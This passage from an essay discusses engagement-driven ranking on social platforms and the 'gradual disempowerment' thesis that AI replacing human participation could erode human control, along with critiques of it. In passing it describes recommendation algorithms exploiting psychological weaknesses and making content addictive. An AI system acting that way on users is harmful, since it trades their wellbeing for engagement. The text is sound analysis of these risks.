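Competition is a more plausible constraint on owners. Narayanan thinks a purely chronological feed is unrealistic for a large platform with rivals, and TikTok's success put pressure on Facebook and Instagram to recommend more posts from strangers. In Project Syndicate's *The Algorithm and Its Discontents*, the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Ilan Strauss argue that big technology companies maximise shareholder value by maximising engagement, often at the expense of their own longer-term aims.

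But large platforms have considerable freedom despite competition. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025) describes them as competing in "one of the most concentrated markets". YouTube survived its fall in views in 2012, and Facebook accepted a fall in time spent in 2017. How long such freedom lasts depends on how quickly users leave a platform that adopts a less engaging metric. If a platform with 50 million users lost 2 per cent of them a year, it would still have about 41 million after ten years, but at 20 per cent a year it would have about 5 million.

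### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could eventually take control away from everybody. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, people lose influence. Anyone who resists the change loses ground to competitors who do not, so it could happen without a plot or a power-seeking AI system, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator specified.

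They give ranking systems as one example, writing that tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content increasingly addictive and that human creators already cater to what the algorithms promote. Applied to platforms, the argument is that an owner who chooses a metric that favours less addictive content will lose users, money and eventually the power to choose the metric. Creators could lose influence too. A platform that depends on people's posts has to keep those people willing to post, but it would depend on them less if AI could produce the posts.

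*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the convincing accounts of such disempowerment either require AI systems with the wrong goals or end with a few people holding power. It argues that only a few companies and governments matter, that their leaders would have strong reasons not to lose control, and that they could agree to compete less fiercely. It concedes that AI already exploits psychological weaknesses, as on TikTok, but expects people who fall for this to do visibly badly and others to copy those who choose better.

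On platforms, the first objection is stronger than the second. Zuckerberg and Musk have kept far more power over what people see than any user or creator has, so concentration of power describes their companies better than a general loss of control. People are less likely to learn by watching others, because someone who loses an hour of sleep to videos every night may not look much worse off than their neighbours, and nobody can easily tell how much of the difference is due to the feed.

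Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that such scenarios leave out conflict and organised opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. This is slightly unfair, because they do describe how societies develop "antibodies" to new technologies, including social media algorithms. They worry that AI will change culture faster than these defences can form.

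Instagram's history offers some support to both sides. In 2015, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time people spent on it. Organised opposition led to a court-approved settlement limiting teenagers' use, but only in 2026, and the settlement left Meta free to choose what the ranking maximises.
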